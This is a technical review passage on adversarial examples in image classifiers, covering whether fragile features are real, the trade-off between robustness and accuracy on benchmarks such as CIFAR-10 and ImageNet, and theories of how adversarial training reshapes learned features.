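Springer and colleagues argue that many fragile features are small parts of larger, robust patterns rather than unrelated quirks of the dataset. For instance, the texture of a dog's nose may be a fragile cue within the robust pattern of the whole dog. If they are right, these fragile features are not separate from the robust ones, though talk of removing them suggests they are.

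To test this, they combined Ilyas and colleagues' two experiments. They trained networks on relabelled adversarial images, so that only fragile features were useful, then tested them on images rebuilt with a robust network, so that only robust features should predict the label. If the two kinds of features were independent, the networks should have done no better than guessing.

Accuracy on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 images was 21% to 23% with random targets, but only 11% to 14% with fixed targets, which control for leakage. Guessing would give 10%. On ImageNet-9, a small-image version of Restricted ImageNet, fixed-target accuracy was 22% to 24%, compared with 11% for guessing. Springer and colleagues treat these figures as lower bounds because the misleading robust features reduce accuracy.

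The effect on CIFAR-10 is small, and the test assumes that the rebuilt images contain no fragile features, which later work has cast doubt on. The effect on ImageNet-9 is larger, but the prevalence of dog images could affect it if the test set isn't balanced. The experiment makes it plausible that fragile and robust features overlap, but it doesn't show how common the overlap is.

Springer and colleagues also rebuilt CIFAR-10 images with different networks and tested whether an ordinary network could classify them. It correctly classified 58.3% of the images rebuilt with another ordinary network and 79.9% of those rebuilt with a slightly robust one, trained with an ℓ2 budget of 1/16. Ordinary networks thus seem to have more in common with a slightly robust network than with one another. Slightly robust networks also produced adversarial examples that transferred better, especially when the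 attacker wanted a particular wrong answer. Shared fragile features may therefore be only part of the reason attacks transfer, since features that are a little more robust seem to transfer best.

### Do fragile features work under other training objectives?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned whether fragile features are useful beyond predicting labels. A meaningless mark added to every picture of a cat would also help a network predict the label "cat". They proposed counting a feature as useful only if it helps under several kinds of training, including some that don't use labels.

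They used the rebuilding method of Ilyas and colleagues to make robust and non-robust versions of two image collections, then trained networks on them in four ways: ordinary training with labels, contrastive learning (which matches altered copies of the same image), masked image modelling (which fills in hidden patches), and diffusion (which removes noise). They then trained a linear classifier on each network's internal features and divided its accuracy by the accuracy of the same method on the original images.

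On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, the non-robust images gave 65% of normal accuracy when training used labels but only 14% when it used diffusion. The robust images gave 88% and 86%. On CIFAR-10, the lowest figure across the four training methods was 31% for the non-robust images and 79% for the robust ones. Li and colleagues concluded that fragile features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. As evidence, they found that adversarial examples made for a network trained in one way rarely fooled networks trained in another.

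This is good evidence that fragile features are specific to the training objective, but it doesn't undermine the explanation of why ordinary classifiers are vulnerable. A classifier trained with labels can still rely on a shortcut that is useless for every other purpose, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut. Li and colleagues also took all their non-robust features from networks trained with labels, so their test would not detect any fragile features that other kinds of training produce.

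### Why rebuilt images give only limited robustness

Li and colleagues also questioned whether training on the rebuilt robust images makes a network robust. Networks trained on them without labels had hardly any robustness under AutoAttack, and even the network trained with labels had little against ℓ∞ attacks. The researchers took this as a sign that robust features alone may not be enough to make a model robust.

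*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* has figures for a comparable CIFAR-10 experiment, using PGD:

| Training | ℓ∞ ε = 3/255 | ℓ∞ ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, images rebuilt with a robust network | 42.2% | 2.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 83.2% | 61.6% |

The larger budget allows much bigger changes than the one Ilyas and colleagues used. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so changing all of them by 8/255 is a change of 1.74 in ℓ2, about seven times the smaller of their budgets, 0.25. The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Training on the rebuilt images protects a network against small attacks but not against larger ones that an adversarially trained network mostly withstands.

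The 2026 paper then examined what attacks exploited when they succeeded against the network trained on rebuilt images. At 8/255, nearly all of these attacks also affected other networks trained in the same way, which suggests that they used fragile features of the data rather than quirks of one network. When the researchers rebuilt images again, using the network trained on rebuilt images as the filter, the results looked more like those from an ordinary network than those from the robust network.

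Their explanation is that the training images don't determine which features a network will use. A picture rebuilt from robust features still contains edges, textures and colours that a new network can combine into fragile features, and ordinary training does nothing to prevent this. If this is right, selecting the right inputs can't guarantee robustness in a deep network, because the network computes its own features from the inputs that remain.

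### How many attacks use fragile features?

The same paper also estimated how often attacks exploit features of the data by testing them on four more copies of the attacked network, trained from different random starting points. Each image's score measures how much the attack changed the copies' average output. A score near 0 means the attack hardly affected the copies, and a score of 1 means it changed their output as much as swapping the image for a real one of the target class. The table counts successful attacks with scores below 0.1 as bugs.

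| ℓ∞ budget | Robust accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network | Share of successful attacks that are bugs |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

The smallest successful attacks are mostly bugs, and larger ones mostly use features that the copies share. The pattern was similar against an adversarially trained network, but the attacks needed larger perturbations. Bugs made up 36.6% of the successful attacks at 8/255 and 3.5% at 32/255.

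The two weaknesses also respond differently to changes in training. Sharpness-aware minimization trains a model toward weights where the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. At a budget of 1/255, it raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1% and reduced the share of bugs from 64.3% to 27.8%. But it left the average ℓ∞ change needed to manipulate the shared features at 0.013, while adversarial training raised it to 0.051.

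These shares count a feature as real only if the retrained copies respond to it. Springer and colleagues suggest that different networks may learn different fragile features from the same data. A useful feature that only the attacked network had learned would count as a bug, so *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* may overstate how common bugs are. The paper also describes bugs and feature-based attacks as the ends of a continuous range, so the cut-off of 0.1 is only a convenient way to separate them.

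### Fragile features in medical images

Most of this work uses photographs of animals and vehicles. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* repeated the relabelling experiment on five sets of small medical images, including tissue slides, chest X-rays and retinal scans. The researchers altered each correctly classified training image towards a random wrong class with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, relabelled it as that class, and trained a new network on the altered images. They measured balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight.

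The new networks did much better than guessing on all five sets. They scored 59.2% on tissue slides, where guessing would score 11%, and 81.6% on pneumonia X-rays, where guessing would score 50%. But the study used only random targets, so some of this accuracy could come from the leakage that Goh identified. A fixed-target version would make the case much stronger.

The researchers also compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, both on normal images and on images with blur, noise and other artificial damage.

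| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, normal | 88.6% | 76.1% |
| Tissue slides, damaged | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans, normal | 82.9% | 72.6% |
| Retinal scans, damaged | 27.7% | 60.9% |

Under AutoAttack, the ordinary networks scored almost zero on every set, while the adversarially trained ones scored between 57% and 74%. The adversarially trained networks also did better on damaged images in every set except the pneumonia X-rays. So fragile features seem to help most when new images closely resemble the training images, and a hospital with different equipment can't assume that resemblance. But the study didn't test images from other hospitals. It also didn't train the ordinary networks on damaged images, which might have narrowed the gap.

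### When fragile features mislead without an attacker

A predictive feature can point to the wrong class on a normal image. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for unaltered images on which fragile features mislead an ordinary network. They ran an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

| | Number of images | Share |
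|---|---|---|
| Both networks right | 33,071 | 66.1% |
| Only the ordinary network right | 5,002 | 10.0% |
| Only the robust network right | 2,140 | 4.3% |
| Neither right | 9,787 | 19.6% |

Zhang and colleagues use the term "jammed" for the 2,140 images that only the robust network classified correctly. For each of 17 robust networks with various designs and budgets, about 3% to 5% of images were jammed.

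Such images fit the theory. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the average of 10,000 weak features is wrong on 0.13% of examples, and the strong feature is right on 95% of those. The ordinary network is still more accurate overall, because the number of images that only it gets right is more than twice the number that only the robust network gets right.

Showing that fragile features cause the errors is harder. Zhang and colleagues filtered out fine detail, and the ordinary network's accuracy on the jammed images rose from 0% to 31.8%. A stronger filter lowered its accuracy from 100% to 23.7% on the images that only this network had classified correctly. But the way they chose the images would produce some of this by itself. The network's accuracy started at 0% on one group and 100% on the other, so almost any change to the images would push the first up and the second down.

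Zhang and colleagues also transplanted the fine detail of jammed images onto images that both networks had classified correctly. The ordinary network gave these hybrids the jammed image's wrong label only 0.17% of the time. They concluded that the misleading detail works only in combination with the layout of its original image. Another possibility is that the images receiving the detail were so easy to classify that the network was unlikely to give them one particular wrong label out of 1,000.

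Cropping 2% from the edges moved 738 of the 2,140 images out of the jammed group and brought 873 new ones in. This is consistent with fragile cues that depend on exact position, but also with the images being borderline cases. The ordinary network's average confidence was 52% on the jammed images and 66% on the images that only it had classified correctly.

Comparing two ordinary networks would help decide between these explanations, but Zhang and colleagues report no such comparison. If a second ordinary network also corrected about 4% of the first one's answers, and filtering and cropping affected those images in the same way, there would be little reason to think fragile features were the cause.

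## Must a robust classifier be less accurate?

If networks get part of their accuracy from fragile features, making them robust should lower it, and in early experiments it did. On CIFAR-10, Tsipras and colleagues measured a standard accuracy of 92.20% after ordinary training and 79.57% after adversarial training against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. Few users would accept a loss of almost 13 points, since most systems receive far more ordinary inputs than adversarial ones.

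People who call the trade-off between robustness and accuracy inevitable may mean that it is unavoidable for some data, that it is unavoidable for photographs, or that current training methods produce it. Theorem 2.1 proves the first claim, using artificial data.

### How large the gap is now

The gap has narrowed a lot since 2018. The table gives CIFAR-10 results at the same budget, 8/255, from the model tables in *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues. WideResNet is a common family of image networks, and the two numbers after the name give a network's depth and width.

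| Network and training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, ordinary | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| WideResNet-70-16, robust, no extra images (2020) | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| WideResNet-70-16, robust, extra images (2020) | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| WideResNet-28-10, robust, synthetic images (2023) | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| WideResNet-70-16, robust, synthetic images (2023) | 93.25% | 70.69% |
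| WideResNet-94-16, robust (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Extra images made the biggest difference. In 2020, they raised the standard accuracy of the same network design by 5.8 points and its robust accuracy by 8.7. By 2023, researchers got even better results with images generated by diffusion models. Using a much larger network helped less. With synthetic images, going from WideResNet-28-10 to WideResNet-70-16 added 0.8 points of standard accuracy and 3.4 of robust accuracy.

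For WideResNet-28-10, the gap in standard accuracy between the ordinary and the robust network is now only 2.3 points. But this comparison favors the robust network if the ordinary one was trained without synthetic images.

The gap is wider on ImageNet, where RobustBench uses a budget of 4/255. An ordinary ResNet-50 has a standard accuracy of 76.52%, while the best robust ResNet-50 on the list has 64.02%, with 34.96% robust accuracy. The most robust model, a transformer called Swin-L, has 78.62% standard accuracy and 59.68% robust accuracy. It is more accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50 even on unmodified images, but it is also much larger and has a newer design. Larger networks do better on both measures. When one group trained ConvNeXt networks of four sizes, standard accuracy rose from 72.72% for the smallest to 77.00% for the largest, and robust accuracy rose from 49.46% to 57.70%.

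*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary ones. The ten most robust models trail the best ordinary model by an average of 5.85 points on CIFAR-10 and 13.06 on ImageNet. Robustness explains only part of these gaps. The best ordinary ImageNet model, CoCa, was trained on a huge collection of captioned images, which gave it advantages that the robust models lacked. When Bunzel instead matched each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the average gap was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. But those averages cover every robust model since 2018 or 2019, including many weak early ones, so they overstate how much accuracy the best models lose by being robust.

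Bunzel also notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024. The leaderboard therefore doesn't show whether anyone has narrowed the gap further since then.

The size of the gap also depends on the budget. For an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, RobustBench lists a robust WideResNet-70-16 with 95.74% standard and 82.32% robust accuracy. Its standard accuracy is higher than the ordinary WideResNet-28-10's, and 0.4 points higher than the closest ordinary match Bunzel could find. The robust network also had extra training images, but the result fits the theory, in which a budget well below the weak features' signal barely reduces accuracy.

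### The argument from separated classes

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) makes the best-known argument that the trade-off is not inevitable. If images of different classes are far enough apart, an attacker who can make only small changes can't turn an image of one class into an image of another. A classifier could then, in principle, classify every image correctly even under attack.

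A distribution is *r-separated* if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. To test whether real images meet this condition, researchers took every training image in four data sets, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and found the closest training image with a different label, using ℓ∞ distance.

| Data set | Usual budget (ε) | Closest pair from different classes | Distance divided by 2ε |
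|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 18 |

Every ratio is above 1, so all four sets pass. The distances from test images to training images of other classes were slightly larger still. Yang and colleagues did have to set aside a few bad examples: a duplicate picture with conflicting labels and one very noisy image in SVHN, and three pairs of duplicates and two noisy images in Restricted ImageNet.

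Their theorem states that every r-separated distribution has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy against changes of size r. The proof constructs one. Let 𝒳⁽ⁱ⁾ be the set of all possible inputs of class i. The classifier measures the distance from an input x to each of these sets and picks the nearest:

$$g(x) = \arg\min_i \; \mathrm{dist}\big(x, \mathcal{X}^{(i)}\big)$$

An unmodified image is at distance zero from its own class's set and at least 2r from every other set. If an attacker moves the image by less than r, it stays within r of its own set and more than r from the others, so the classifier's answer doesn't change. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, more than three times the usual attack budget.

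Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off in image classification is "not intrinsic" and results from current training methods. Replying directly to Tsipras and colleagues, they noted that the artificial distribution in that work is not r-separated, because normal distributions are unbounded and examples of the two classes can in principle be arbitrarily close together. They added that Theorem 2.1 requires a budget of at least 2r, whereas real budgets are far smaller than r.

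The first part of this reply is correct, but the second part uses r for two different quantities. In the theorem's condition, r is the signal of a single weak feature (η above), while in the measurements it is half the distance between the closest images of different classes. Yang and colleagues showed that budgets are small compared with the distance between images, but this does not show how budgets compare with the signals of individual features.

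### Separated samples can still have a trade-off

We can test the argument on the artificial data of Tsipras and colleagues, where the trade-off is certain. If samples from that distribution also look well separated, then separation in a sample can't rule out a trade-off.

This calculation uses 50,000 examples, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, with 10,000 weak features and a signal of 0.03. For two examples from different classes, the difference in each weak feature is normally distributed with mean ±0.06 and standard deviation √2, or about 1.41. The ℓ∞ distance between the examples is the largest of these 10,000 differences in absolute value, typically about 5.6. The sample contains about 625 million pairs from different classes, and the closest pair is about 4.4 apart, compared with a budget of 0.06.

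That is 36 times 2ε, compared with 3.4 times for CIFAR-10. Both datasets pass the separation test, and the ratio for the artificial data is about ten times larger. Even so, any classifier with 99% standard accuracy on the artificial data has at most 19% robust accuracy.

Collecting more data wouldn't expose the problem. The classes overlap, as Yang and colleagues pointed out, but two examples from different classes are unlikely to come within 0.12 of each other unless the number of examples in the sample has more than 5,000 digits.

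The theorem still holds for the sample itself. If the nearest-class classifier is built from 60,000 stored examples, including the 10,000 meant for testing, it classifies all of them correctly, and no attack with a budget below about 2 can cause an error on any of them. But it does this by memorizing each example's class. On new examples it would be right only slightly more than half the time, because random noise largely determines which stored example is nearest.

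Yang and colleagues recognized part of this difficulty. They wrote that their results don't guarantee perfect accuracy and robustness on new data, because their theorem concerns the full distribution while their measurements concern particular images. They still expected both to be high on the test sets, reasoning that images of different classes that are very close together are too rare to appear there. This doesn't follow, because the test sets in the artificial data also contain no close pairs, yet no classifier chosen without seeing the test examples can be both highly accurate and highly robust on them.

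They also cite studies that estimated the lowest possible robust error on standard data sets and found it to be zero at typical perturbation budgets. These estimates use the same finite collections of images, so they have the same weakness.

None of this shows that a trade-off between robustness and accuracy is unavoidable for photographs. CIFAR-10 may be separated in the way the theorem requires, and a classifier that is both robust and accurate may exist for it. But the distances between its images are not good evidence either way.

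### Too little data

Yang and colleagues also trained networks in several ways, and their results are better evidence that current methods are at fault. One method, TRADES, trains a network to classify unmodified images correctly while penalizing any change in its output when an image is altered within the budget. Yang and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 networks with ten steps of PGD at ε = 0.031.

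| Training | Standard, training images | Standard, test images | Robust, training images | Robust, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 93.81% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 99.84% | 83.51% | 93.45% | 43.51% |
| TRADES | 98.93% | 84.46% | 91.23% | 48.58% |

The adversarially trained network is both accurate and robust on the images it has seen. Its difficulty is with new ones, where it loses 16 points of standard accuracy and 50 points of robust accuracy. Ordinary training loses only 6 points of standard accuracy. (Ten-step PGD is a fairly weak attack, so the robust accuracies are probably somewhat too high.)

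Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training to reduce overfitting, helped in some cases. With TRADES, it raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images from 48.58% to 52.32% and hardly changed standard accuracy. On SVHN, another robust method with dropout reached 95.19% standard accuracy, close to the 96.66% of an ordinary network with dropout. On MNIST, robust training did not lower standard accuracy. The larger of two networks scored 99.51% after ordinary training and 99.59% after TRADES, which also gave it 98.73% robust accuracy at ε = 0.1.

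These results suggest that robust training needs more data than ordinary training. Yang and colleagues cite a theoretical example from Schmidt and colleagues (2018), a linear classification problem in which robustness to ℓ∞ attacks requires more training examples than accuracy alone.

A similar calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose there are 10,000 features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a signal of 0.1, some varying with the label and some against it. The attacker can shift each feature by up to 0.05, half the signal, so with unlimited data a classifier could be almost perfect with or without an attack. The learner has to estimate which way each feature varies from n training examples. It does this by averaging the product of label and feature, and uses the averages as weights.

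| Training examples (n) | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 16% |
| 30 | over 99.99% | 79% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 99.8% |

With ten examples, each weight is the true signal of ±0.1 plus random error with a standard deviation of 0.32, so most weights are mainly error. These errors do little harm on a normal new example, because they are unrelated to the example's own noise and mostly cancel. Under attack, their effects add up because the errors increase the ℓ1 norm of the weights. Standard accuracy is already high with ten examples, but training on more shrinks the errors and makes the classifier robust.

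This explains why robust accuracy can be low when data are scarce, but the trade-off is a fall in standard accuracy. According to Yang and colleagues, Raghunathan and colleagues studied that fall using an artificial problem in which adversarial training overfits. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), they then proposed robust self-training, in which an ordinary network labels a large pool of unlabelled images and a robust network learns from both those and the original images. The unlabelled images shrank the gap in standard accuracy. A large gap remained when Yang and colleagues tested a version that used only labelled images.

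Results on RobustBench also suggest that the trade-off between standard and robust accuracy is not fixed, since extra data improved both. A WideResNet-28-10 that learned from extra unlabelled images in 2019 has 89.69% standard and 59.53% robust accuracy, while a slightly deeper network trained with TRADES that year has 84.92% and 53.08%. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) likewise credits unlabelled data with pushing "the trade-off frontier outward".

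One early result seems to conflict with this. Tsipras and colleagues trained networks against ℓ2 attacks on training sets of different sizes. With few examples, adversarial training raised standard accuracy, especially on MNIST, probably because it discouraged overfitting. Over the range they tested, this benefit faded as the training set grew, and eventually the adversarially trained networks became less accurate than the ordinary ones.

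The two findings are compatible if the gap first opens and then narrows as the amount of training data grows. Tsipras and colleagues used at most the full standard training sets, while later researchers used far more data. One 2021 model on RobustBench was trained with 100 million synthetic images, 2,000 times the number of images in CIFAR-10's training set. Extra data may also improve ordinary networks, so that part of the gap remains.

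### Does the value of fragile features limit the loss?

If non-robust features cause the trade-off, its size should depend on how much they contribute. Liu (2026) derived a bound of this kind in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*. It applies to a classifier whose score is a sum of feature contributions, H₁(x) + H₂(x) + … The bound assumes an idealized attack that leaves the contribution of each robust feature unchanged and exactly reverses the contribution of each non-robust feature.

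Liu measures performance by a linear loss, −yH(x), which is the negative of the margin. The robust contributions cancel when one subtracts the loss without the attack from the loss with it, which leaves

$$\text{change in loss} = 2\,\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\,y \sum_{l \,\in\, \text{non-robust}} H_l(x)\Big]\Big|$$

The expectation is the usefulness of the non-robust features, as Ilyas and colleagues define it but without scaling the features to unit variance. A classifier can drop these features without loss if it doesn't benefit from them.

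For the average of the 10,000 weak features, the attack changes the loss by only 0.06 but reduces accuracy from 99.87% to 0.13%, so a change in loss can be a poor measure of a change in accuracy. Liu conjectures, but doesn't prove, a direct limit on robust accuracy that would become stricter as a classifier became more accurate and its fragile features more useful.

For non-linear losses, Liu gives an upper bound instead. If the loss can't change by more than K times the change in the margin, the printed bound is K times the expression above. That is too strong, because fragile features can help on some images and hurt on others, so that their average usefulness is zero while the attack still does damage. Suppose robust features contribute 0 to the margin on half the images and fragile ones contribute 1, while on the other half they contribute 2 and −1. Every margin is 1, so a support vector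 machine's loss is zero. Reversing the fragile contributions gives margins of −1 and 3 and an average loss of 1, but the printed bound is zero. Taking the absolute value inside the expectation, for each image separately, repairs it:

$$\text{change in loss} \;\le\; 2K\; \mathbb{E}\,\Big|\sum_{l \,\in\, \text{non-robust}} H_l(x)\Big|$$

Even the corrected bound only limits how much an attack can harm a single classifier. It doesn't limit how much standard accuracy a robust classifier must lose. With the linear loss, the formula does suggest a link between the two. Removing the non-robust features without changing the other weights raises the loss on normal inputs by exactly half as much as the attack would have. In practice, though, training would adjust the remaining weights, and the robust features might partly compensate for the removed ones.

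### Which trade-off is unavoidable?

Both sides have claimed more than their results show. Bunzel describes Tsipras and colleagues as showing that the trade-off is "inherent, not merely an artifact of suboptimal training". Yang and colleagues concluded the opposite about image classification from the distances between images. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes only the more careful claim that "there are distributions" with such a trade-off, which is true even if photographs have none.

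Human vision suggests that a classifier of photographs can be robust and fairly accurate, since a change of 8/255 rarely affects what people see. But it may not show that a robust classifier can match the best ordinary networks. Tsipras and colleagues point out that people are less accurate than machines on some benchmarks, perhaps because machines use brittle features that people ignore. They also allow that perfect robust classifiers may exist for a given benchmark. Even then, networks that currently depend on brittle features would lose accuracy when robust training removed those features.

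Accurate networks may be fragile because of how they were trained, so their fragility doesn't show that accuracy requires it. *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) cites work showing that gradient flow, an idealized form of gradient descent, can lead some two-layer networks to accurate but fragile solutions even when robust ones exist. It also cites a study that traces such fragility to gradient descent averaging several predictive directions into a single fragile one.

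With current methods, the trade-off is real but irregular. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trains a single network against a range of budgets and varies how often it sees unmodified images. Showing them more often had different effects on two CIFAR-10 networks:

| Network | Unmodified images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
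| WideResNet-28-10 | fewer | 94.19% | 48.27% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | more | 94.56% | 46.63% |
| ResNet-18 | fewer | 92.08% | 43.45% |
| ResNet-18 | more | 92.77% | 44.85% |

The larger network gained 0.4 points of standard accuracy and lost 1.6 points of robust accuracy, as expected if the two trade off, but the smaller network improved on both. The larger network's standard accuracy is within about half a point of the ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on RobustBench, so a network can be considerably robust and lose very little accuracy. However, the most robust WideResNet-28-10 on RobustBench, with 67.73% robust accuracy, has 2.6 points less standard accuracy than the ordinary one.

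A fairer test for photographs would be to train ordinary and robust networks of the same design on the same images, then repeat this with more and more images. If the gap in standard accuracy shrank towards zero, lack of data would be the likely cause. If it levelled off above zero, the fragile features would be a better explanation, though an imperfect training method could produce the same result. RobustBench can't be used for this comparison because its CIFAR-10 table has only one ordinary network.

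## Does adversarial training work by discarding weak features?

In a linear classifier, ℓ∞ adversarial training discards weak features by giving zero weight to those whose signal is smaller than the attacker's budget. Deep networks are harder to describe because they have no single weight for each pixel. A pixel's influence depends on the rest of the image, and the network learns its own features, which training can drop, alter or rearrange. Theorists studying small non-linear networks have reached different conclusions.

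### Sparser input gradients

The closest thing a deep network has to a weight for each pixel is its input gradient, which lists how fast the output or the loss changes as each pixel changes. When the budget is small, the worst ℓ∞ attack moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss, so

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta) \;\approx\; L(x) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_1$$

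This is the non-linear counterpart of the ε‖w‖₁ penalty, so adversarial training should concentrate a network's gradients on fewer pixels.

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, proved a result of this kind for two classes and networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. (A ReLU unit outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise.) They let the numbers of training examples and hidden units grow without limit, while the budget and the weight decay, a penalty on large weights, shrink to zero at matched rates. With n examples, for instance, there could be n hidden units and a budget and weight decay of n^(−1/3) each. The trained networks then have a subsequence that converges to a classifier f with the lowest possible expected loss. Among all the classifiers that tie for the lowest loss, f has the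 smallest value of

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla f(x)\|_1 + \alpha\,[f]$$

Here [f] is the smallest weight-decay penalty among networks of any width that compute f, and α is the limiting ratio of weight decay to budget. So adversarial training acts as a tie-breaker that favours small, and therefore often sparse, gradients.

The theorem concerns a variant of adversarial training that is equivalent to it only for certain losses. The tie-breaker also has no effect with the usual cross-entropy loss, because ties can't occur. That loss is strictly convex, and the theorem assumes that examples can fall anywhere in the input domain, so if two different functions tied for the lowest loss, their average would have an even lower one. The approximation above, which applies at a fixed small budget and to networks of any depth, probably better explains what happens in practice.

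Lunk and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several adversarial training budgets. Even a small budget, which left standard accuracy about the same, considerably lowered the average ℓ1 norm of the gradients. More gradient entries also fell below fixed thresholds, but this is partly because the gradients were smaller overall.

A better measure is Hoyer sparsity, which ignores scale. It is 0 when all entries have the same magnitude and 1 when only one entry is not zero. It too rose with the budget. Lunk and colleagues give exact figures for two-layer networks that tell frogs from ships in CIFAR-10:

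| Training | Hoyer sparsity of the gradients |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, with or without weight decay | 0.12 |
| Adversarial | 0.20 |
| The variant in the theorem | 0.22 |

These values are low. A list of 3,072 random numbers from a normal distribution, one for each colour value in the image, would score about 0.21. Adversarial training made the gradients more uneven, but it didn't confine them to a few pixels. On ImageNet, too, very few gradient entries were exactly zero, although most were close to it.

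Training against ℓ2 attacks changed the networks' robust accuracy and the ℓ1 norm of their gradients, but the gradients' Hoyer sparsity stayed about the same or fell. This fits the dual-norm rule, under which only ℓ∞ attacks lead to an ℓ1 penalty. Sparser gradients therefore can't explain how adversarial training works in general. Even a very sparse gradient would not amount to feature selection, because its large entries could fall on different pixels in each image, and the network could still use every pixel.

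### Cleaning features instead of dropping them

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, proposed that adversarial training hardly discards any features. In their theory, each image combines a few patterns from a large dictionary, and each pattern counts for one class or the other:

$$x = Mz + \xi \qquad\quad y = \operatorname{sign}(w^{\star}\cdot z)$$

The columns of M are the d patterns, z holds their strengths in this image, and ξ is noise. Only about k of the strengths are nonzero. The vector w* gives how much each pattern counts and for which class.

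They proved that ordinary training of a two-layer ReLU network on such data produces many hidden neurons with weights of roughly this form, up to scale:

$$w_i \;\approx\; M_j + \frac{k}{d}\sum_{j' \ne j} w^{\star}_{j'} M_{j'}$$

The first term detects a single pattern. The sum, which Allen-Zhu and Li call a dense mixture, adds a small amount of every other pattern, each with the sign that matches the label. The mixture builds up because each step of gradient descent adds whatever currently correlates with the label, and the mixture always does. An ordinary image contains too few patterns to activate the mixture much, so ordinary training does not remove it.

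An attacker can easily excite the mixtures. Suppose there are a million patterns, and each image contains 400 of them with strength 0.05 and random signs. Suppose also that each pattern has one neuron, which outputs zero unless the pattern is present, and that all the constants the theory leaves open equal 1. Each image then has a Euclidean length of 1, and the network's output typically has a magnitude of about 1. On an ordinary image, the mixtures increase the output by only 16%.

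An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.01 can shift all million patterns by 0.00001 each. These shifts add up to 0.004 in each neuron's mixture, and the 400 active neurons together move the output by 1.6, enough to reverse most decisions. Without the mixtures, the attacker's best option would be to shift only the 400 patterns in the image, which would move the output by 0.2.

According to Allen-Zhu and Li's theorems, ordinary training gives almost perfect standard accuracy but almost no robust accuracy, even with unlimited data. Continuing with adversarial training then gives almost perfect robust accuracy, while changing the weights by only a vanishingly small fraction of their size. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that adversarial training mostly purifies a small part of each feature, and that it neither learns new robust features nor removes existing non-robust ones.

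They found a similar pattern in AlexNet, an early deep image network, and in ResNet-34, both trained on CIFAR-10. They compared weights by cosine similarity, whose magnitude is 1 for vectors along the same line and 0 for vectors at right angles. For most neurons, the weights before and after adversarial training had a similarity of around 0.8 or higher, while the similarity to the random starting weights was around 0.2 or lower. In ResNet-34, robust accuracy rose from 0% to more than 42%, and standard accuracy went from above 80% to above 65%.

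Some of this similarity comes from the experiment's design, because adversarial training started from the ordinary network's weights. Allen-Zhu and Li report that networks trained this way perform no worse than ones trained adversarially from random weights. But a network trained from random weights could reach the same accuracy with different features.

The theory also undermines selecting features by how well they predict the label, because in this model the *robust* features are weakly correlated with it. In the example, a pattern that is present agrees with the label only 52% of the time, and its signal averaged over all images is less than a millionth. A filter that ranked patterns by either correlation or signal size would discard all of them. The purified network is robust because a pattern has a strength of 0.05 whenever it appears, and an attacker with a budget of 0.01 cannot create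 or erase it. Averaging the signal over all images hides this strength when a feature is usually absent.

Allen-Zhu and Li proved that, on data where each input contains only a few of many possible patterns, linear classifiers and even polynomials of any fixed degree have a robust error of almost 50% or more against ℓ∞ budgets that an adversarially trained network withstands. Unlike a neuron with a threshold, these classifiers can't ignore small changes in the many absent patterns. Feature-selection rules that work for linear classifiers may therefore not carry over to deep networks.

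### Data with separate fragile features

A different model of the data gives a result much closer to the original idea. In *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, Li and Li (2024) divide each image into patches. A few patches contain a strong, robust feature of the class, like a cat's ears, and many contain a weaker, non-robust one, like the texture of its fur. The attacker's ℓ∞ budget is of the same order as the strength of the non-robust features, so an attack can replace one class's non-robust feature with another's.

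Li and Li proved that ordinary training of a two-layer convolutional network mainly learns the non-robust features, although a robust solution also exists. Adversarial training suppresses the non-robust features and strengthens the robust ones. Their analysis goes beyond the linear result of Tsipras and colleagues by following the features through the training of a non-linear network. Li and Li's experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN support the theory.

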